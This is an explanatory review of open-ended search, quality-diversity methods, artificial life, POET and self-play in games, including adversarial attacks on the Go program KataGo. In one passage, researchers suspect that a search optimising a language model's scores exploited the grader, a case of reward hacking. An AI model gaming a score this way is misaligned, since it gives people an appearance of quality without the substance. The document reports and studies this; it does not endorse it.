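The quality of a poem is harder to measure than speed. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used language models to write new texts, grade them and assign them to cells. For poetry, the grid combined five genres with five tones. GPT-4 rewrote a poem from the archive in another genre and tone, assigned the result to a cell, and rated it from 1 to 10. After 200 rounds the QD-score averaged 130 out of a possible 250. Writing 200 poems without guidance gave 76, and rewriting the same initial poem each time gave 99.

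Much of this gain may have come from the list of cells. When the researchers told GPT-4 which genre and tone to aim for in each rewrite, the QD-score was about the same as when they requested new poems of random genres and tones. With an older version of GPT-4, rewriting did better. Someone who can name every cell in advance can ask for a poem for each one, so there is little left to discover by keeping an archive.

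The same model graded the poems during the search and in the final comparison, so the QD-score was not an independent check. For opinion pieces and short stories, the researchers and some colleagues read and graded a sample without knowing which method had produced each text. Quality-diversity search had clearly beaten every alternative when models did the grading. Its QD-score from the human readers' grades was 0.772, against 0.767 for reusing one fixed prompt, and the fixed prompt's texts had the higher average rating, 4.13 against 3.90. The readers and the model also agreed less about texts that the model had scored between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspect reward hacking, in which a search raises the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

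The descriptors also caused problems. When the grid sorted stories about a spy and a politician by which of them was the hero, many focused on the hero and included little about how the two characters interacted. Neither the score nor the descriptor specifically measured that interaction.

### Can a system learn its own descriptors?

Building human knowledge into a descriptor can greatly improve results. When Ecoffet and colleagues replaced the coarse images with the character's room and position, the level, and the keys it held, Go-Explore's average score on *Montezuma's Revenge* rose from 43,791 to 1,731,645. For the six-legged robot, the choice of descriptor hardly mattered. Six features chosen at random from a list of 63 gave a recovery speed of 0.232 metres per second, compared with 0.241 for leg contact. But Cully and colleagues had compiled the list from features of walking, so even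 the random choice relied on human knowledge.

Some researchers have tried to do without such knowledge. Cully (2019), in *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors*, used dimensionality reduction to compress a detailed record of behaviour into a few numbers, and found behaviours similar to those from handcrafted descriptors. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, start from how often a controller visits each state and takes each action, then reduce this pattern to the few dimensions that best distinguish the controllers.

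With these methods, no one has to decide beforehand that leg contact matters. Someone still chooses what to record and how to compress it, and the largest differences in a recording may not be useful. If a camera films a robot in front of a windblown tree, much of the variation will be in the leaves. Even Go-Explore, which uses coarse images, needed a criterion for how coarse they should be. The archive would become unmanageable if every frame had its own cell, and there would be nothing to explore if all frames shared one. The program therefore sets its own descriptor by adjusting the coarseness to maximise a function that people wrote to reward a balance between these extremes.

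Researchers also tend to return to human-chosen descriptors when they evaluate the results. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) presents a method that learns its descriptors, but measures its coverage and QD-score on a hand-coded grid. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) likewise projects solutions from methods without a grid onto a predefined one. The human choice then affects evaluation instead of selection, so it cannot steer the search. A learned descriptor also gets credit only for variety along dimensions that people had already thought of.

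More recent systems leave the choice to language models. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses one to generate many combinations of success condition, score and descriptor, because designing a good combination by hand takes expertise. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) has no grid. It recommends items such as companies to acquire, each with a written reason. A language model compares each new recommendation with the three most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is novel. Novel recommendations are added to the archive, and the others must first beat their nearest neighbour in a comparison where the judge doesn't know which of the two is new.

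The judge learned some standard of difference in training, even though nobody lists the ways in which two recommendations can differ, and a second trained model determines which three entries the judge is given. So there is still a measure, but it is harder to inspect than a grid of heights and weights.

### Why the grid fills up

A finite grid limits how long the search can keep improving. In the nine-cell example, coverage cannot exceed 9, and if no robot can go faster than 10, the QD-score cannot exceed 90. The growth of the six-legged robot's archive slowed well before the grid was full. The first million evaluations filled 10,670 cells, and the next 19 million filled only 2,298 more, for a total of 83% of the grid. Some of the remaining cells may be physically impossible to fill. Faster gaits could still replace those in the archive, but by 40 million evaluations few new gaits were good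 enough to enter, and Cully and colleagues ended the search.

A larger grid postpones the plateau. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) point out that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of descriptors. With five intervals each, six descriptors give 15,625 cells and twelve give about 244 million. The search could keep filling new cells for much longer, but many of the new solutions might differ from their neighbours in ways that no one would notice. The same could happen without a grid. In Ishida and colleagues' system, a recommendation that the judge rates as novel enters the archive without having to beat any other, so the archive could keep growing even if the differences between recommendations didn't matter to anyone.

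Another remedy is to destroy most of the archive. The textbook chapter *Open-ended Neuroevolution* describes a 2015 simulation by Lehman and Miikkulainen in which each organism had a position on a 401-by-401 grid and an inherited probability of changing position when it reproduced. Without extinctions, the population spread until it filled the grid. In another version, extinctions at random intervals each killed all but five organisms. Lineages that moved readily into the empty cells left more descendants, so they were more likely to survive the next extinction. After many extinctions, the survivors were about 50% more evolvable than organisms from the population without extinctions. In a second experiment, with two-legged walkers, the population recovered from each extinction and eventually filled more cells than a population that had never gone through one.

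The inherited probability acts as a very simple improver, since it determines how readily an organism's offspring explore. Repeated extinctions made it better at producing offspring that explore, although no one was scoring it. But a probability cannot rise above 1, and the grid stayed the same size throughout.

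## Can a process with no set goal keep producing new abilities?

Biological evolution has no stated goal, yet it has kept producing new kinds of organisms for billions of years. Researchers in artificial life, who study evolution by simulating it, have tried to build computer worlds that do the same.

### Programs that compete for memory

In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a world inside a computer's memory whose organisms are short machine-code programs that copy themselves. Random bit flips mutate the programs. When memory fills, a routine called the reaper kills old or defective programs to make room for new ones. Ray set no target, but Tierra still has a selection signal. As *Creativity in Evolution* explains, organisms in such systems need scarce memory or processor time to survive and reproduce, so natural selection favours those that outcompete their neighbours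 for it.

The first program had 80 instructions. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, its smallest descendant had 22 and reproduced almost six times as fast. Ray (1995) reports that parasitism, immunity, hyper-parasitism, sociality and cheating emerged from an ancestor that could only copy itself. The social programs could reproduce only in groups, and the cheats inserted themselves between members of a group and briefly took over the copying. Each new strategy became part of the other programs' environment, so what counted as a good program changed as the programs evolved.

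Adami and Brown (1994), in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, put similar programs on a two-dimensional grid, where each interacted only with its neighbors, and bred some that could do simple computations. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* describes sudden transitions in Avida, in which a genome that copied itself faster displaced its competitors.

Neither Tierra nor Avida kept producing new abilities. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* notes that Tierra produces most of its diversity in the earliest stage of a run. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* says researchers have long recognised that evolution in both systems is not open-ended, probably because the programs quickly exhaust a fairly simple environment. Avida's developers responded by specifying a sequence of arithmetical operations for the programs to master. This gives the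 programs more abilities to evolve, but it also brings back goals that people set.

### Telling adaptation from mere change

A simulation can go on producing different programs long after it has stopped producing useful innovations. To detect the difference, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard devised evolutionary activity statistics, which treat survival as evidence of usefulness. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, gave each component of a system, such as a genotype, a counter that goes up by one for every time step it survives. If D(t) components exist at time t, and component i has reached a count of aᵢ(t), the mean activity is

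$$\bar{A}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_{i} a_i(t)$$

If three genotypes have survived for 10, 4 and 1 steps, their mean activity is 5. Another statistic, new activity, covers only components that have recently survived long enough to suggest they are useful.

Some components survive by luck, so Bedau and colleagues ran a neutral shadow of each simulation, a copy in which births and deaths happened at the same moments but chance determined which organisms reproduced and died. Subtracting the shadow's activity from the simulation's leaves the part that adaptation explains. Random parent selection served as a similar control in the maze experiments.

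Echo, a model by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate, showed no adaptive activity at some settings and bounded activity at others. The fossil record, taken from one catalogue of 7,111 families and another of 3,358 families of marine animals, showed unbounded activity, because the number of families kept growing while new activity stayed positive. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1998), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, found a similar contrast between the biosphere and two artificial systems. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that the artificial system Tierra did not show unbounded activity either.

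But the comparison is uneven. The fossils had no neutral shadow, because Bedau and colleagues took a family's presence in the record as good evidence that it was well adapted. Recent fossils are also more plentiful than old ones, which by itself makes diversity seem to rise. The Echo runs used a single site with a fixed supply of resources, which limits how many genotypes can coexist.

An artificial system eventually passed the test: Geb, a virtual world of up to 400 organisms with neural networks for brains. Channon's *Passing the ALife test* reports a run of six million time steps and more than 580 million reproductions, in which mean activity kept rising. Channon then criticised the test because a single component that never dies can raise the mean forever. If nine of ten components are always new and the tenth is as old as the run, mean activity is about 100 after 1,000 steps and about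 1,000 after 10,000. When measured by the median instead and corrected for the shadow, Geb's activity appeared bounded. Channon distrusted that result too, because a shadow gradually drifts away from the run it should mirror.

In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built toy models to meet the same standard and called their success "underwhelming", though Channon disputes that they met it. Activity is a proxy, and someone can deliberately raise it without producing anything like the biosphere.

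### Sixty thousand generations in a flask

Living organisms can also evolve under conditions that stay the same. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. Every day, a researcher transfers 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium, where glucose is the scarce resource. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. A lineage that outgrows the others makes up more of the next day's sample, without anyone ranking the bacteria. Selection therefore depends on the conditions in the flask, which people chose.

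The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations, so they can revive old bacteria and make them compete with later ones. Relative fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates during the competition. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, report the curve that best fitted the first 50,000 generations:

$$w(t) = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950}$$

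Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. The curve reaches 1.46 after 10,000 generations and 1.72 after 60,000, so most of the gain comes early, but the curve has no upper limit. An alternative curve that levels off at 1.70 fitted less well.

The two curves differ most in their predictions for later generations, so Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. Fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The curve without a limit had predicted a rise of 3.9%, and the curve with a limit 1.3%.

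Fitness can rise without an upper limit and still rise very slowly. If the fitted curve held indefinitely, the bacteria would reach twice the ancestor's fitness after about 286,000 generations, or 119 years of daily transfers. Reaching three times its fitness would take about 20 million generations, or roughly 8,500 years. Bedau, Snyder and Packard call a statistic unbounded only if its highest value divided by the time elapsed does not shrink to zero. Fitness on this curve would be bounded by that definition, even though it has no upper limit.

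The result also depends on using competition as the measure. *The stagnation paradox* points out that when the evolved populations grow alone under the standard conditions, they yield fewer cells than the ancestor, partly because their cells are larger. Lenski and colleagues' new tests used a strain from generation 40,000 as the opponent instead of the ancestor, so they also had to assume that the results don't form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An earlier study of one population, with hundreds of competitions, found no significant sign of such cycles.

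Several populations evolved much higher mutation rates, and their fitness then rose faster than the others'. This changed the improver, since mutation produces the candidate changes to the bacteria. But a beneficial mutation tends to help less in bacteria that are already fitter, which works against any acceleration.

Most of the measured gain is in doing one thing better, not in acquiring new abilities. The clearest new ability appeared in one population, which began to feed on citrate, an ingredient of the medium that neither the ancestor nor the other populations could use. The standard fitness test does not work on that population, so Lenski and colleagues left it out of the new measurements.

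### A system that makes its own obstacle courses

If a fixed environment slows improvement, a system might do better by changing its environment as it learns. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) tried this with simulated two-legged walkers. POET starts with one walker on flat ground and repeats three steps.

1. It copies courses whose walkers already score at least 200 points and randomly alters their gaps, stumps, stairs or roughness. It discards a new course if the walker from the parent course scores below 50 or above 300 on it, and gives priority to the most novel of the rest. When there are too many active courses, the oldest retire.
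2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It periodically tries walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

A walker solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. POET admits courses on which a walker scores between 50 and 300, so some may be ones the walker can already finish. No one tells POET which course to reach, but every walker has the same fixed objective, a reward for moving forward with deductions for tilting, effort and falling. The limits of 50 and 300 also reflect a human judgement about difficulty.

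Transferring walkers between courses can help in unexpected ways. In one run, a walker learned to cross flat ground without fully standing up. POET put a copy on a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand and jump. POET then transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, where further training produced a faster gait that scored 349. Without the transfer, the original walker reached 309 with the same amount of training. In runs with no transfers, POET solved none of the hardest class of courses.

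Wang and colleagues also trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had solved, using the same learning algorithm. On courses with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, the best scores from five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6 respectively. The walkers learned to stop in front of obstacles because the penalty for falling was 100 points. This is another case of deception, and more training on the same course did not fix it.

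Another set of walkers practised on a series of courses whose obstacles grew steadily towards those of the target course. They often managed the easier targets but not the harder ones. However, the comparison favours POET in two ways. The targets came from courses that POET had already solved, whereas someone who cares about one particular course has no guarantee that POET will ever produce it. The other walkers also received only as much training as POET had used along the target's line of ancestors, which leaves out the training it did on other branches.

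### Counting what it creates

POET's original courses had a few kinds of obstacle, and people chose the features used to tell courses apart. In *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), small neural networks generate the terrain by computing a height for each horizontal position. The system judges a course's novelty by how the walkers rank on it. Suppose three walkers rank A, B, C on flat ground. A bumpy course where they rank in the same order adds nothing new, however different it looks, but a course with stumps where they rank C, B, A is novel. If ranks run from 0.5 for the best to −0.5 for the worst, the ranks of A, B and C are (0.5, 0, −0.5) on flat ground and (−0.5, 0, 0.5) on the course with stumps, and the distance between them is √2, or about 1.41.

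This measure needed 82% more computation than the handmade one to match its results on the original courses, but it can compare terrains that no one had thought to describe. People still choose the walkers' reward, and all the rankings are based on that reward.

Wang and colleagues measured progress by the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A course counted if it was neither too easy nor too hard when judged against every walker the run had produced so far, and if some walker later solved it. In the original POET, the count flattened after about 20,000 iterations as the system ran out of new obstacles. In Enhanced POET, it rose almost in a straight line until the runs ended at 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Each run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

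Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to difficulty, since walkers need more training on hard courses before those courses can have offspring. They still expect the count to flatten eventually, because a two-legged walker can physically cross only a limited number of courses.

*Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) treats a rising ANNECS as a sign that an algorithm keeps producing novel and interesting environments. But the count is only a partial check, because it reuses the difficulty rule that decides which courses enter the system. It also treats a course that requires a new skill the same as one that requires a small adjustment to an old skill. The walkers tend to specialise, so a higher count doesn't mean that any single walker can do more. POET itself doesn't get better at inventing courses or training walkers, because both procedures stay the same.

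### Which tasks are worth learning?

Learning progress, or how fast a learner's score on a task is rising, is another signal for choosing tasks. Wang and colleagues mention a method called Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning, in which a teacher program selects the tasks where the student's learning curve is steepest. For example, the teacher would pick a task where the student's success rate rose from 30% to 42% over the last hundred attempts, rather than one where it stayed at 98% or 0%.

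Selecting tasks by learning progress can also rule out those that depend on luck, which a rule about difficulty can't do. A student who guesses coin tosses will be right about half the time, so the task looks moderately difficult, but the success rate will never improve. People still have to supply the tasks and a way to score them. A student can also make steady progress on something pointless, such as memorising one list of random digits after another.

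*OMNI* (2023) addresses this problem by using a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to select tasks that are interesting as well as learnable. The idea is that a model trained on human writing has learned some of what people find interesting, even though no one can write a formula for it.

In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the model also writes new tasks, including the code for their environments and rewards, so it isn't restricted to one kind of obstacle course. Its input for each new task includes a few related tasks from the archive. The model then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is interesting, for instance because it is surprising or worthwhile. This second check helps because the whole archive doesn't fit into the model's input, and because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with a good one.

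Both systems get their taste from humans, through the model's training data and the prompt that describes what "interesting" means. The model may copy that taste poorly, as models did when Earle and colleagues used them in place of Picbreeder's visitors.

### Open-ended for whom?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, propose a definition of open-endedness that does not mention goals. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which might be scientific papers or trained walkers. An observer studies the first t of them and predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is. The system is novel to this observer if

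$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

In words, however far ahead the observer looks, something even harder to predict comes later. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. Learnable means that seeing more of the sequence always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

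A television showing random static is not open-ended, because once an observer has learned the noise's overall pattern, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it may stay surprising, but the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next one.

Now consider a counter that starts at zero and moves one step left or right on each toss of a fair coin. One observer wants to predict its position and measures the loss by the squared error. The best guess is always the counter's current position, and the expected loss is

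$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)] = T - t$$

After 10 tosses, the expected loss for predicting the counter's position is 10 at toss 20 and 20 at toss 30, so the system is novel. Waiting until toss 15 reduces the loss for toss 20 from 10 to 5, so the system is also learnable. The counter is therefore open-ended for this observer. A second observer of the same counter predicts only whether each toss will be heads or tails, and is wrong half the time however long the sequence. For that observer, the system is neither novel nor learnable.

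Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on what the observer wants to predict. The example also shows that a system can be open-ended in this sense without improving, since the counter never gains an ability. The definition needs a fixed loss function, but that function is the observer's, and the system may have no access to it.

Hughes and colleagues accept that whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. An observer who already knew the perfect strategy would never find its play novel. An average player would eventually be unable to learn from it, while an expert could follow it for longer. They argue that once the observer is fixed, experiments can test whether a system is open-ended. They also require the observer to choose the loss function without knowledge of the system, so that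 no one can pick a loss to get the answer they want.

The verdict can also change over time. Hughes and colleagues report that AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated three-dimensional world, began to level off in novelty after about a month. They attribute this to limits on the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. They expect POET to level off too, once its walkers can cross every possible terrain.

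*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to language-model agents that modify their own code. The system keeps every agent that runs and shows basic coding ability, and lets agents share what they have learned. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 71.0%, compared with 56.7% for a method that kept lineages separate and produced a similar number of agents. But the system does have a goal, because it chooses parents by multiplying their success on coding tasks by the square root of their novelty. It also ran for only 30 iterations, and Weng and colleagues switched to a stronger language model for the last ten, so the later gains don't show that the agents would have kept improving on their own.

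## What does self-play in games measure?

Self-play is training in which a system's opponents, tasks or comparisons come from itself or its earlier versions. Setting the right difficulty is simpler in a two-player game than in POET, which has to check that each new obstacle course is neither too easy nor too hard for its walkers. In a two-player game, a copy of the player is always an equal opponent, because it gets better whenever the player does.

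The best-known success of self-play is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the program the rules but no human games, so its first moves were random.

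### Learning from a search

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network. It takes in a position and produces a probability p for each possible move, along with a value v, which forecasts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program uses the network to look ahead in 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position. At every step along the way, the simulation takes the move a with the highest value of

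$$Q(s,a) + c_{puct}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions that move a has led to so far, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term favours moves with a high P and a low N. As simulations accumulate, Q matters more, and most simulations go to moves with a high Q.

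Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search discovers that C captures a large group of stones, and tries the three moves 320, 160 and 1,120 times. Dividing by 1,600 gives new probabilities π of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. These usually make for much stronger play than the network's own, so they become its training target. The result of the game, z, becomes the target for the value. Training reduces the loss

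$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises errors in the forecast, the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and the search's, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small. The updated network then guides the next search, which produces better targets.

The first run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but had first been trained on human games.

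Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did but played worse Go, and the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that was applied to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

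### An exact verdict, but only on games

The rules of Go provide a reference check, a fixed source of correctness outside the loop. They determine the winner of every finished game, however strong or weak the players are. Winning is also exactly what the designers want, so the result of a game is not a proxy for something else. (Language models that compete with themselves usually lack such a verdict.)

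AlphaGo Zero tested the strength of its new versions. After every 1,000 training steps, the new version played 400 games against the best version so far, and took over generating the training games only if it won more than 55% of them. An equally strong version would pass this test about 2% of the time. The three-day run had some 700 tests, so about 14 versions would have passed by luck even if none had been better. That would do little harm, since each replacement would be as good as the version it replaced. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used its latest network. It beat AlphaGo Zero 60–40, which suggests that the test was not essential, although AlphaZero also trained on twice as many positions per step.

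Self-play can proceed without measuring strength, but the results of the games don't show whether the player is improving. Leaving aside any advantage from moving first, a player facing a copy of itself wins as often as it loses, whether it is a beginner making random moves or a champion. To see progress, an observer has to match different versions against each other.

The usual way to summarise such matches is the Elo system, which assigns every player a rating r. In the form that Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) give in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, the probability that A beats B is

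$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The constant α sets how much each point of a rating lead raises the predicted odds of winning. On AlphaGo Zero's scale, a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning, or odds of 3 to 1, and a lead of 400 means odds of 9 to 1. The 40-day player was rated 5,185 and AlphaGo Master 4,858, so the formula predicts that the 40-day player would win about 86 of 100 games, close to the 89 it actually won.

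Only the differences between ratings have meaning, since adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all the predicted results unchanged. The result of a game is absolute, but a rating describes how a player does against the opponents it has met.

### Beating the last version and going nowhere

Suppose a system learns rock-paper-scissors by training each version to beat the one before. Version 1 nearly always plays rock, so version 2 learns to favour paper, version 3 scissors and version 4 rock. Versions 1 and 4 play the same way, so each would win half of their games against each other. But if each version wins 75% of its games against the last, every round looks like a gain of about 200 Elo points. Adding up these gains would put version 4 about 600 points above version 1, which implies that it would win 96% of their games.

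Matching every version against every other would remove the false gain. Rock, paper and scissors would then get equal ratings, because each wins as often as it loses. But equal ratings would predict that each side wins 50% of the games between any two of them, when one side wins 75%.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric game in which one side's gain is the other's loss splits into a transitive part, which ratings describe fully, and a cyclic part, in which every player's wins and losses cancel out across all opponents. For example, players A, B and C could have ratings of 0, 1 and 2, and a cyclic part that gives B an extra 3 against A, C an extra 3 against B, and A an extra 3 against C. B then beats A by 1 + 3 = 4, and C beats B by 4. A beats C by 3 − 2 = 1, despite having the lowest rating. If the cyclic part were only 1, A would lose to C and the ratings would correctly predict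 the winner of every match.

Self-play works well where the transitive part of a game dominates, because it keeps the opponent close to the learner's own strength. On AlphaGo Zero's rating scale, a 20-point improvement raises the chance of beating an equal from 50% to 52.7%. Against an opponent 800 points weaker, it raises the chance only from 98.8% to 98.9%, which gives the learner almost no signal. But self-play is reliable only if a player that beats the latest version also beats the earlier ones, which may not be true in a cyclic game.

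### How many opponents are enough?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. In the proof, each player encodes an identification number in the placement of its early stones. Both players then look up the two numbers in a shared table that lists the winner for each pair, and the other player deliberately loses. Since the table can list either number as the winner, it can be filled in so that the strategies form a cycle.

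No serious player would behave this way, and Czarnecki and colleagues place such strategies at a low level of skill. They propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with height representing strength and width the number of cycles at that strength. Mediocre players can have many different combinations of strengths and weaknesses, but there are few ways to play almost perfectly. If so, a program that starts out strong, for example because it searches ahead, needs less variety in its opponents. This may be why a single line of self-play was enough for AlphaGo Zero to keep improving.

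Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea on samples of about 1,000 players per game, including Go on a 3-by-3 board. A simple learner kept a population of players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled. Above a certain size, the population reached the strongest strategy in almost every experiment. Calculating the necessary size in advance is impractical because it would require exploring the whole game.

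The measure of improvement can apply to a whole population of players. Balduzzi and colleagues compare two populations by having each play its best mixture of members against the other's best mixture. A population with only rock and paper loses to one with rock, paper and scissors by an average of 1/3 point per game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Adding scissors improves the population even though scissors is no better than rock or paper. By this measure, adding a player never makes a population worse, just as an accepted change never lowers the best score in any cell of a MAP-Elites archive.

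Balduzzi and colleagues compared training methods in two highly cyclic games about dividing limited resources. They got the best results by training each useful player against the opponents it already beat or tied with, which made the population's members more distinct. Ordinary self-play did worst when only its final player counted, but some of this apparent weakness came from discarding its earlier players. When they kept all of those players as a population, the gap shrank in one game, and in the other self-play slightly outperformed two of the three population methods.

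DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the video game *StarCraft II*, in a league whose players faced a range of past players. The league also included exploiters, which specialised in finding the other players' weaknesses. An exploiter may be a poor all-round player, so selecting players by their average results could eliminate it. It is still useful in the league because other players improve by learning to withstand it.

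### Superhuman programs with a beginner's weakness

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns through self-play much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an adversary program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. According to the project's page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won 97.3% of games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, far more than superhuman play requires.

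The adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo misjudges whether the ring is safe, a mistake that human players easily avoid. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand and beat several superhuman programs. Yet the adversary plays so badly that it loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. If cycles do become rare near perfect play, KataGo may be further from perfection than its record against ordinary opponents suggests.

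At first, the adversary served as an outside check on KataGo. KataGo's developer then added positions from the attack to the self-play games, and the program learned to defend against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against this defence and two others. For the second defence, an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

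| Program attacked | Positions examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before the repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two repairs seem to have helped, since the adversaries won less often, although the programs also searched more. A different adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the nine-round defender, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring, but one led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, then used the rule against repeating a position to stop KataGo from recapturing.

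In Tseng and colleagues' nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. Once the training includes an attack, surviving it is no longer an independent check, so someone has to find another attack.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the weakness, because two different kinds of network had it. A program that trains only against itself may never meet the positions it misjudges, since its opponent plays the same way. Their argument against self-play is by elimination, and they allow that the cause may be deep learning more generally. They suggest training with populations of opponents but did not test this.

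In 2026, the KataGo project released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes their analysis as significantly stronger, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This doesn't show whether they also resist a newly trained adversary, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer was no safer than its predecessors.

### What limits a self-taught player?

Perfect play is one limit on how much a program can improve at a game. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) studied this with Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. On a 9-by-9 board, small programs based on AlphaZero came within 50 Elo points of perfect play after about three hours of training on one graphics card. At that level, a program would win about 43% of its games against a perfect opponent. The training time needed to get this close grew roughly exponentially with board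 size.

Below the ceiling, progress is regular but increasingly expensive. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises the finding for Hex as

$$r \propto \log(C)$$

where r is the Elo rating and C is the amount of computation used in training. If ten times as much computation added 400 points, the next 400 would require ten times as much again. Each new player would win 90% of its games against the last, so progress would look steady from one version to the next, while the gain per unit of computation kept falling. Expressed as odds against a fixed opponent, the same results would show a ninefold increase at each step.

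This pattern depends on the network growing along with the computation. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) trained players of Connect Four and Pentago until they stopped improving, and found that their final ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of network parameters. A network of a given size therefore levels off even when better play is still possible.

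Searching during play raises the limit again. The AlphaGo Zero network trained for 40 days was rated 5,185 when it searched and 3,055 when it played its first choice without looking ahead. In Hex, a player can make up for less training by searching more, and the amount of extra search needed is predictable.

Ratings can also stop rising while players still have more to learn. Many experts believe that chess is a draw with best play, and Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale. If two chess programs never lose, they will have equal ratings even if one evaluates far more positions correctly than the other.

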